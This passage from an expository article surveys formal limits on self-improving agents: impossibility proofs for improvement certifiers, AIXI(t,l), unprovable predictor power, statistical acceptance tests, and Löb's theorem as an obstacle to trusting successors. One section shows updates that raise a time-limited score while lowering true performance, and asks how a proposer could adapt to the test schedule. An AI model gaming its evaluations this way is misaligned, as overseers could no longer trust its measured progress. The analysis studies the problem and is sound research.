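If the certifier approves $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the certifier is wrong in both cases.

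The candidate has to pass its own text to the certifier. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, because for any computable way of rewriting program texts, some program behaves exactly like its rewritten version. The candidate also relies on the certifier always halting, since otherwise the candidate might run forever.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For a fixed $p$, whether $q$ improves on $p$ depends only on the function $q$ computes, so no algorithm can decide it. Their proof also constructs, for any given certifier, an explicit program that the certifier gets wrong. The proof works for any score that depends only on the computed function, as long as some program scores higher than another. One such score is an agent's expected reward over a fixed number of steps, because a policy is a function from histories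 to actions.

Letting the certifier toss coins does not solve the problem. Suppose a randomised certifier always halted and, for every pair of programs, gave the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. For each pair, it could make only finitely many different sequences of tosses before halting. A deterministic program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve when this was at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect certifier, which is impossible.

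Keeping the certifier's code secret is a partial defence. It stops whoever writes the candidates from constructing $q$ directly, but $q$ still exists, so there is still no guarantee that the certifier is right about every program. The writer may also learn to predict the verdicts from past approvals and rejections, or from a reviewer's comments. Moser and colleagues leave one alternative, consulting a person, because their theorems apply only to checks that a program carries out.

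### Searching a list of proposals

It would be enough for a self-improving agent to find one improvement whenever one is proposed, without judging every possible program. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, a program that reads $p$ and the code of a second program that lists proposals. The searcher must always halt and either return a proposal from the list or report that it found no improvement. It should return only improvements, and return one whenever the list contains one.

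This is impossible too. Let the first proposal on the list be a candidate $q$ and every other proposal be the current program $p$. The candidate runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$, and 1 otherwise.

If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ scores 0. If it does not return $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement on $p$, so the searcher has to return something. But the only other program on the list is $p$, which is not an improvement on itself.

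Moser and colleagues have published versions of both impossibility proofs written for the proof checker Lean, along with a positive theorem about searches with a time limit.

### Listing the provable improvements

These two theorems don't apply to the Gödel machine because its search for a proof does not have to end. But a machine that limits proof length is a certifier. Suppose it approves a replacement only if it finds a proof in A of at most a million lines. If A is sound, the machine never approves a program that is not an improvement, so it must reject the self-referential candidate $q$, which then outputs 1. One can prove this in A by tracing $q$ step by step, but the proof must have more than a million lines, or the machine would have found it. This improvement is therefore provable, and the machine misses it only because of the limit on proof length.

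Without the limit on length, $q$ would wait forever for the search to end. It would never output anything, so it would not be an improvement.

Moser and colleagues have a separate argument for machines that never stop searching. A program can search through all the proofs of A, so the pairs $(p,q)$ for which A proves an improvement form a computably enumerable set, but the pairs for which $q$ is actually an improvement do not. Let $q$ be a program that outputs 1. It improves on $p$ exactly when $p$ never outputs 1 on input 0. If we could list all true improvements, we could therefore list all the programs that never output 1 on input 0. We can also list the programs that do, by running every program for longer and longer. Any given program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, which would solve a problem equivalent to the halting problem.

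If A is sound, only some of the true improvements are provable. Infinitely many are missing, because otherwise a program could list every true improvement by printing the missing pairs first and then the provable ones. This also holds after the designer adds any number of new axioms, as long as the stronger system is sound and a program can still check its proofs.

The argument counts pairs, but a Gödel machine has only one current program. With this score, such a machine misses either every improvement or none. If A can prove that the current program scores 0, it can also prove every improvement, by running the replacement until it outputs 1. If the current program scores 0 but A cannot prove it, then A again cannot establish the value of carrying on with that program, so it cannot prove that any replacement is better, even one that outputs 1 immediately.

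A more demanding score produces missed improvements even when the machine can prove that its current program is bad. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 on every input, and 0 otherwise, and let the current program always output 0. For each program $r$, define a replacement $q_r$ that, on input $n$, runs $r$ for $n$ steps, then outputs 0 if $r$ has halted and 1 if it hasn't. This replacement is an improvement exactly when $r$ runs forever. If A could prove every true improvement of this kind, we could list every program that never halts and so solve the halting problem. A therefore misses infinitely many of them. One is the $q_r$ whose $r$ searches for a contradiction in A, much as the button's environment searches for one in ZFC.

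Missing these programs doesn't lower the machine's score, since a program that outputs 1 without running anything has the same top score, and A can prove this in a few lines. The infinite number of missed improvements is also less significant than it sounds, because adding unused lines to one missed program gives as many more as we like. For an agent that maximises utility, the important figure is the gap between the best program and the best one it can prove to be an improvement. That gap is 0 here and 1 for the button, and the argument about computably enumerable sets doesn't determine its size.

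### Programs that must not overrate themselves

Hutter's AIXI(t,l), the slow solver in the lever example, also depends on proofs, but of a different claim. It follows whichever program gives the highest rating $w_k$ of its own future reward, so a useless program could take control by giving itself an enormous rating.

To prevent this, Hutter introduced a condition called "valid approximation" in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). A program $p$ meets the condition if, in every cycle and after every possible history,

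$$w_k^p \;\le\; V_\xi^p,$$

where $V_\xi^p$ is the reward that $p$ can really expect from then on under the prior $\xi$. This is the claim that AIXI(t,l) looks for proofs of during its set-up phase.

For AIXI(t,l), a proof only has to show that a program's value is at least as high as its rating. AIXI(t,l) then compares the ratings instead of proving that one program beats another, so it avoids the hardest part of a target theorem, the upper bound on the value of carrying on. As a result, it may follow the wrong program. Suppose program X is worth 0.9, but its highest rating with a short enough proof is 0.5. If program Y is worth 0.6 and has a short enough proof for that rating, AIXI(t,l) will follow Y.

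Hutter's guarantee has the same restriction. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* restricts the comparison to policies that meet the size and time limits and have a short enough proof of valid approximation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) suggests that if some program could outperform human intelligence, AIXI(t,l) would too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. For this to hold, the program's ratings must be provably honest and high enough for AIXI(t,l) to choose it.

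Hutter expected the behaviour of AIXI(t,l) to approach that of AIXI "in some sense" as the limits on time, program size and proof length all grow. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* disputes this, and calls AIXI(t,l) "needlessly complicated". It proposes computing better and better approximations of AIXI's values and stopping when time runs out. This method does converge to AIXI and requires no proofs about the programs, so the formal system in AIXI(t,l) only adds another possible source of error. The method works because AIXI's values are limits of computable approximations, but an agent that stops early has no guarantee that its current approximation is close.

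### Predictors too powerful to verify

An agent that cannot see its whole environment has to predict what it will observe next. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that beyond a certain level of ability, no one can prove how good a predictor is.

In Legg's setting, a predictor reads the first bits of an infinite sequence and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if no one can tell when it has made the last. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor is $n$-powerful if it learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$.

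No predictor learns every computable sequence, because we can always generate one in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit, the opposing sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A program for the opposing sequence only has to run the predictor and flip its guesses, so it is barely longer than the predictor. An $n$-powerful predictor must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$, or it would fail on a sequence it is supposed to learn.

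Such predictors exist. One runs every program of up to $n$ bits and ignores those that eventually stop producing output. To do this, it only needs the number of programs that produce output forever. As in the contest based on Blum's theorem, one missing number would be enough to pick the correct program from a list of candidates.

A cannot supply the missing number if $n$ is large. A program could search the proofs of A for a statement of the form "$p$ is $n$-powerful" and print the first such $p$. The program would consist of the number $n$ and a fixed part containing the axioms and the search procedure. Suppose the fixed part takes 900 bits and $n$ is 1,000, which takes about 18 bits to encode. If the search succeeded, this 918-bit program would output $p$, so the complexity of $p$ would be at most 918. But a 1,000-powerful predictor needs a complexity of about 1,000. (These figures leave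 out some small constants.) The search must therefore fail, and A cannot prove any true statement of this form for a larger $n$ either.

Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable formal systems. He assumes that A is consistent. Consistency is enough if A can also prove that powerful predictors are complex, because A could then refute its own claim about $p$.

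Legg extends the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. A Gödel machine could never prove that a switch program will eventually learn every environment up to some high level of complexity. But a target theorem does not require such a proof. The lever machine proved that its switch program was better without proving that the program could learn anything.

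Another of Legg's results makes the limit less worrying. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$-th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to generate. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one that matches the sequence so far. It fails only on sequences that need $2^n$ steps or more infinitely often, which is already more than $10^{30}$ steps at the 100th bit. An agent using the Speed Prior would give such environments very little weight. The predictor is far too slow to use, however, so the result removes an obstacle to proof but doesn't provide a practical program.

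### Tests with a time limit

Moser and colleagues show that a complete search is possible if we score programs only on what they do within a time limit. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher considers a fixed number of candidate programs, allows a fixed number of steps to produce each one, and runs each for at most $T$ steps. It returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. The search always ends, returns only improvements in $J_T$, and finds one if any candidate within its limits is an improvement.

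The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem because it runs out of time and scores 0. It would have to run the whole searcher inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps.

The same method works for an agent in a partially observable environment. It requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and rational probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate from the history. Under these conditions there are only finitely many histories, so the searcher can compute the expected reward exactly.

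The rational numbers matter because no algorithm can always tell whether two computable real numbers are equal. With arbitrary computable probabilities, the searcher could only approximate the two utilities. It could still safely accept a replacement whose approximate utility was higher by more than some fixed margin, but it would miss smaller improvements.

A time limit creates a different problem, even without self-reference or an adversary. Suppose a program's true score is the number of six tasks it eventually solves, and its bounded score counts only those it solves within the time limit. The first program solves all six, but none within the limit. Each replacement then solves one task faster but fails at another.

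| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A searcher that uses the bounded score accepts all three updates because each raises that score by 1, but each also lowers the true score by 1. With $2k$ tasks, $k$ updates of this kind raise the bounded score from 0 to $k$ and lower the true score from $2k$ to $k$.

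A proof-based agent that maximised the true score would make none of these changes. All four programs halt on every task, so A can prove exactly how many tasks each one solves, even where a test would need more time to observe the result. Moser and colleagues suggest a less demanding safeguard, occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. In the example, a long enough test would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whoever proposes the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

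Proofs don't help if the utility function measures the wrong thing. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider agents that rewrite themselves after proving an immediate gain in utility, where utility may be only success on the data collected so far. Their example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups using the sign of a polynomial. If the agent is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit, it may keep doing so until it can fit any labels, including random errors, and a good fit is then little evidence that it will sort new points correctly.

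Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the variety of rules it can ever reach has a fixed bound. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's variety of rules below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. A Gödel machine judges changes by expected reward over the rest of its life, so it would have a reason to avoid this kind of overfitting if its axioms described how new data arise.

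### Tests that cover every input

A few tests can sometimes establish how a program behaves on every input, if the tester already knows something about the task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies a learner that asks a teacher questions and must determine when it no longer needs the teacher.

In one example, the learner knows that the answer for any whole number is the sum of some fixed selection of its last three binary digits, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, but it doesn't know which digits to add. It asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers, "add the last two digits" and "take the third digit from the right". Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have shown which rule is correct, because they give different answers for 1. Three well-chosen questions are enough to determine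 the answers for all whole numbers.

The learner can be certain only because it started with a correct description of the possible rules. Lu proves that no algorithm can produce a set of separating questions from arbitrary programs, even if there are just two and both always halt. A search will eventually find an input that separates the two programs if they compute different functions, but it will go on forever if they compute the same one. An agent can therefore use a set of separating questions that its designer has supplied, but it has no general method for finding one.

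### Accepting a small risk of error

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues replaces the proof with a statistical test. It compares the new program with the current one on randomly sampled tasks and switches only if the results are strong enough. The designer chooses a number $\delta$, such as 0.05, and the probability that the machine ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most $\delta$, however many changes it tests.

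To achieve this, the machine divides $\delta$ among its tests. The $k$-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and one suitable choice is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the first three limits are 0.025, about 0.0083 and about 0.0042, and the infinite series adds up to 0.05. The probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate error probabilities, so it is at most 0.05, even if the tests are not independent.

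For the guarantee to hold, the machine must fix the candidate, the sampling method and the value of $\alpha_k$ before it sees the test results. Each test must stay within its own limit given everything that has happened before, and a test that fails or breaks off still uses up its share of $\delta$. If the utility function also stays the same, and the machine installs exactly the program it tested, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its utility never falls.

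This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's. It concerns average performance on a chosen set of tasks and does not compare switching now with continuing to search. The machine is also not allowed to rewrite the part of itself that runs the tests. The guarantee is consistent with the theorem about certifiers that toss coins. That theorem rules out keeping the risks of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection both small, while Wu and colleagues limit only the risk of wrong acceptance, so their machine may reject a true improvement with high probability.

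Small improvements are especially easy to miss. If results lie between −1 and 1 and the true average gain is $\mu$, one simple test accepts the change with probability at least $1-\beta$ when the number of paired comparisons exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For a gain of 0.01 and a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, this is about 236,000 comparisons in the first test and 368,000 in the tenth. (Better tests may need fewer.)

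Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, the approximate calculation of areas under curves, in 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. A machine that accepted changes after a quick check of eight tasks made at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5 per cent of the trials. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such changes, and its final success rate was 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the quick-check machine, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons.

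That experiment does not show a benefit from dividing up $\delta$. A machine that allowed a 5 per cent risk in every test also made no errors, and it needed fewer comparisons. In simulations with random gains and losses, dividing up $\delta$ reduced the share of trials with an error from between 3 and 4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. But nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that made no difference, and the machine that divided up $\delta$ ended with lower utility because it rejected more real improvements.

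Another test of the method used a neural network that classifies images. The first proposed update was right on 3,941 comparisons where the old network was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old one was right, so the machine accepted it. The next update had looked slightly better in development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the machine kept the network it had.

A machine of this kind can also stop improving. Suppose each test uses at most $N$ new observations, each a win or a loss, and accepts with probability at most $\alpha_k$ when wins and losses are equally likely. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances is then at most $2^N\delta$. This bound may be enormous, but it is finite, so the machine will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if it keeps finding real improvements forever. Letting later tests use more observations can avoid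 this limit, but each new improvement may then require more observations to confirm than the last.

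## Proving that a future version of oneself can be trusted

The missed improvements described so far all depend on an unusual environment, program or scoring rule. Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble in ordinary environments too, because its future self will also act on proofs. To show that a rewrite is worthwhile, the agent has to predict what its successor will do, and the successor will do whatever it can prove to be good. The agent therefore has to prove that the successor's proofs have true conclusions, which is hard because of a theorem by Martin Löb.

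### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to any statement P. If a formal system A with enough arithmetic proves "if A proves P, then P is true", then A proves P.

Anyone who relies on A presumably accepts that conditional for every P. But A can prove it only for statements that A already proves, where it adds nothing. The theorem follows in a few lines from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

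1. Suppose A proves "if A proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "not P" to A as an axiom, and call the new system A⁺. Since P is false in A⁺, A⁺ proves that A does not prove P.
3. If A does not prove P, adding "not P" to A cannot produce a contradiction. A⁺ can prove this too, so A⁺ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, A⁺ is therefore inconsistent.
5. This means that "not P" contradicts the axioms of A, so A proves P.

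Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act only after proving a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same formal system to look for a proof, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine now knows that the system proves the statement, but it cannot conclude that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

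Weaver points out an easy repair, letting the machine act once it has proved that A proves the statement, but this does not cover every case. For each number $n$, let $C(n)$ be the statement that the $n$-th proof in A is not a contradiction. A proves that each $C(n)$ is provable in A: if the $n$-th proof is not a contradiction, checking it shows this, and if it is, A proves everything. But A cannot prove that $C(n)$ is true for every $n$, or even that A proves this general statement, because Löb's theorem limits what A can prove about its own reliability.

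If A is sound, everything it proves is true. Gödel's theorem implies that a sound A cannot prove the general statement, so it also cannot prove the false claim "A proves the general statement".

### An agent that builds its own successor

Fallenstein and Soares's agent takes its fallback action unless a component called the suggester supplies a proof that another action is at least as good. Suppose one possible action is to build a successor of the same kind, with its own suggester, its own fallback actions and a formal system A′.

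Let the agent's present fallback action be worth 0.5. The successor will see a red or a green light with equal probability, and its fallback actions are worth 0.4 after red and 0.7 after green. The agent can try to justify building it as follows:

1. The value of building the successor is the average value of what it will do after each light. (Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the chance that something damages the successor first.)
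2. If the successor always took its fallback action, that average would be 0.55, which is more than 0.5.
3. It is therefore enough to prove that the successor never does worse than its own fallback action.
4. The successor's code shows that it either takes the fallback action or has found a proof in A′ that its action is at least as good.
5. Whatever A′ proves of this form is true.

The first two steps concern the environment, and the fourth only requires reading a program. The fifth is an assumption of trust. If $\Box_{A'}$ means "A′ proves", then A has to prove

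$$\forall n\,\big(\Box_{A'}\,\varphi(n)\to\varphi(n)\big),$$

where $\varphi(n)$ is the claim that the $n$-th combination of light and action is at least as good as the fallback for that light.

If the successor uses the same system as the agent, Löb's theorem allows this only when A already proves $\varphi(n)$ for every $n$. Every action would then be at least as good as the fallback, so the designer would have picked the worst fallback actions available. Adding the fifth step to A as a general axiom makes A inconsistent, since one instance of it is "if A proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to A's consistency.

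An agent that uses ZFC therefore cannot complete the argument, so it rejects a successor that is plainly safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

### What the obstacle rules out for a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine that finds no target theorem keeps running unchanged, so its fallback is another proof-checking machine that uses A. Fallenstein and Soares therefore claim that it cannot prove any action strictly better than carrying on, because A cannot rule out that a contradiction will lead the fallback machine to the best program by luck. The relaxed target theorem has the same problem unless the switch program is provably as good as the best program.

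This conclusion is too strong. The lever was one exception, because the axioms limited what any later program could earn, but a second kind of exception does not require such a limit.

Suppose the solver has nothing to do for the next 100 cycles, and the machine can get a reward of 5 by picking up a token within reach. The token dissolves before the 100 cycles are over, and the environment ends up in the same state whether or not the machine took it. A switch program picks up the token during the solver's share of the cycles, runs the searcher exactly as before, and then restores the solver bit for bit. A can trace those 100 cycles to prove that the searcher starts no other switch during them.

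After that, the two futures are identical. If $V$ is the value of everything that follows, the target theorem is

$$5+V>V,$$

which A can prove as long as $V$ is finite. $V$ may include rewrites based on a contradiction, but the same ones appear on both sides. A Gödel machine compares its old code with its new code directly, so it does not have to evaluate any later proofs that the two futures share.

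This does not help when the change affects the searcher. Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is valuable, but a faster searcher reaches different proofs at different times, so the two futures no longer cancel out. To show that reaching proofs sooner is good, the machine would normally have to show that the switches those proofs allow are improvements, which requires the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. A permanent change to the solver can cause the same problem, since the searcher can read the solver's code and may find different proofs after the change.

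The obstacle therefore mostly affects changes that would make the machine better at improving itself, which are the changes Schmidhuber designed it to find. It does not affect one-off gains.

### A button that never gets pressed

Giving the agent more trust in itself creates a different problem. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. This button is unrelated to the consistency of ZFC. The fallback action is to press it now, which is worth 1. If the agent waits, it keeps its code and faces the same choice in the next cycle.

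With the fifth step available, the agent can prove that waiting is fine. In the next cycle it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If its proofs are always right, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. In the next cycle it finds the same proof and waits again, and it never presses the button because every proof relies on the proof in the next cycle. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

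An agent that uses ZFC does better here. It cannot prove that its next version's proofs are right, so it cannot justify waiting and takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

They report that this happened to a 2013 system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, it also happens to agents that consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A commenter in that discussion suggests that a continuous utility function, such as one with discounting, would probably remove the paradox. With a discount factor of 0.9, for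 example, waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing now is worth 1. The commenter is less sure that we should want such a function, because under it a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough before dying would be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

### Seven rewrites

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about the truth of its own proofs, so the agent can avoid this limit by giving its successor a weaker system. Let $A_0$ be ZFC. Let $A_1$ be $A_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $A_0$ proves is true, let $A_2$ add the same axioms about $A_1$, and so on. All these systems are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which is also the usual assumption for proving ZFC consistent.

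An agent that starts with $A_7$ can justify a successor that uses $A_6$, which can justify one that uses $A_5$. After seven rewrites the agent has only ZFC and cannot repeat the argument. Starting with $A_{1000}$ would only postpone this.

Successors can also prove less than their predecessors. An agent with $A_1$ can prove that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that the consistency button is worth pressing, but its successor with $A_0$ cannot. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfactory.

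### A chain that never runs out

A cleverer construction allows any number of rewrites. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reports it in a short note from a workshop in December 2013, and credits Christiano as well. Number all the possible proofs in ZFC. Let $B_n$ be Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

> If proof number $n$ is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then $B_{n+1}$ is consistent.

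If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can confirm the first half of this axiom for any particular $n$ by checking that one proof. Each $B_n$ therefore proves that $B_{n+1}$ is consistent, and the chain has no last member because the indices increase rather than decrease.

It is less obvious that the systems themselves are consistent. Suppose that ZFC were inconsistent, and that the first proof of a contradiction were proof number $n$. The extra axiom of $B_n$ would then add nothing, so $B_n$ would be equivalent to Peano arithmetic. $B_{n-1}$ would be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to $B_0$. ZFC proves that all systems of this kind are consistent.

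ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, $B_0$ is consistent, or equivalently, that if $B_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If $B_0$ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot do this if it is consistent, so $B_0$ is consistent if ZFC is. The same holds for every later system. The extra axioms are then all true, so the systems are also sound.

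Consistency is a weak form of trust, but it is enough for goals such as "the tank never overflows", where a program can check each cycle. If $B_{n+1}$ proved this claim and the claim were false, the tank would overflow in some cycle. $B_{n+1}$ could verify that overflow by calculation, so it would contradict itself. $B_n$ can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that $B_{n+1}$'s conclusions about such goals are true.

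Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted utility fits the same pattern. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight on cycle $t$, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the expected utilities, between 0 and 1, that the new action and the fallback bring in that cycle. The new action is at least as good as the fallback if and only if, for all $N$ and $N'$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t x_t+\sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{N'}\gamma_t y_t.$$

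The left-hand side is the utility from the new action by cycle $N$ plus the most that it could still add. The right-hand side is the utility from the fallback by cycle $N'$. If all the numbers are rational and a program can calculate them, including the total of the weights, the program can check the inequality for any particular $N$ and $N'$. An agent with $B_n$ can then trust a successor's proofs about utility, and so can every successor after it.

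The chain lets an agent prove that its successor will do at least as well as some fallback, which is a lower bound. A Gödel machine also needs an upper bound on the value of its own future search to prove that rewriting itself now is better than continuing to search, and the chain does not provide one.

### Which goals have an infinite chain

More complicated goals require more trust. A system is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "some number passes this test", and 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an $m$ such that every $n$ passes this test with $m$". *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) sets out which of these properties each system in an infinite chain can prove about the next.

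| Goal | What the agent must prove about the next system | Does a program exist that lists an infinite chain? |
|---|---|---|
| The tank never overflows | It is consistent | Yes |
| The button gets pressed at some time | It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| From some time on, the water stays clear forever | It is 2-consistent | No |

The systems in the second row avoid the procrastination paradox. If an agent waits only after proving that someone will press the button, its conclusion must be correct, so some later version presses it. The negative result in the third row concerns trust in all statements of that form, and an agent with one particular goal might manage with less trust.

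Łełyk and Walsh also describe a chain by Albert Visser in which each system proves that the next can be trusted about any statement in the language of arithmetic. However, these systems are consistent but not 1-consistent, so they prove some false statements of the same form as "the button gets pressed at some time". Before Fallenstein's chain, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed an infinite chain that was also consistent but unsound.

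Even in the sound chains, no version of the agent can use Peano arithmetic to check all the links in advance; it can only check them one at a time. Łełyk and Walsh report that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, for any listable chain of consistent systems, that every system in the chain proves the next one consistent.

### Finite agents and other logics

Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that agents don't need theories of infinite sets. He estimates that the universe can have at most $2^{10^{124}}$ states over the next trillion years. Any claim about a successor is then a claim about finitely many cases, so a program could in principle settle it by checking them all. Hibbard knows of no version of Gödel's theorems for finite domains, and concludes that an agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle. He accepts that the agent may lack the resources to check every case, and would then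 have to search for shorter proofs that it might not find.

Löb's theorem still applies in a bounded form when proofs are limited in length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states Andrew Critch's bounded version. Let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement that depends on a number $k$. Suppose a system proves, for all large $k$ at once, that $\varphi[k]$ is true if it has a proof of length at most $k$. Then $\varphi[k]$ does have such a proof for every sufficiently large $k$. An agent therefore cannot have a single argument for trusting all length-limited successors. It can still prove that no proof within one particular limit reaches a contradiction, as with the finite version of the consistency button, but the proof of this gets longer as the limit rises.

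Other proposals change the logic. Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that the statement of its own consistency is too. By Gödel's theorem, it still cannot prove the consistency statement itself unless it is inconsistent. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true, so the designer has to let the machine act on statements that are merely assertible. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves, and offers two replacements that stay consistent.

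An agent could also keep its proof checker fixed and rewrite only the program that acts. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on such agents, would accept a "fixed meta level" if the rest of the system could still become very powerful. The checker could compare two programs as if each would run forever, without considering later proofs. But the agent that kept postponing its action compared its plans in the same way, and each of its correct proofs led it to wait one more cycle.

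### Trust without proofs

Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to study agents that maximise expected utility and need no proofs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its own later choices. This gives the agent a reason not to modify itself, whereas a Gödel machine needs a kind of trust that gives it a reason to build something better.

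The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and utility can depend only on what the agent does, not on how its code works. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as the best option, without knowing which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

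Suppose the agent will later choose between options worth 0.6 and 0.8. If it values that future choice at 0.8, it gains nothing by committing to the better option now. If it allows for mistakes and values the choice at 0.75, committing now looks better by 0.05. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note on the theorem, shows that no modification looks better by more than this kind of error. A learning agent comes to trust itself completely only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications together.

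The theorem also assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest making this rigorous with the 2013 system by Christiano and colleagues, but that is one of the systems in which the procrastination paradox returns.
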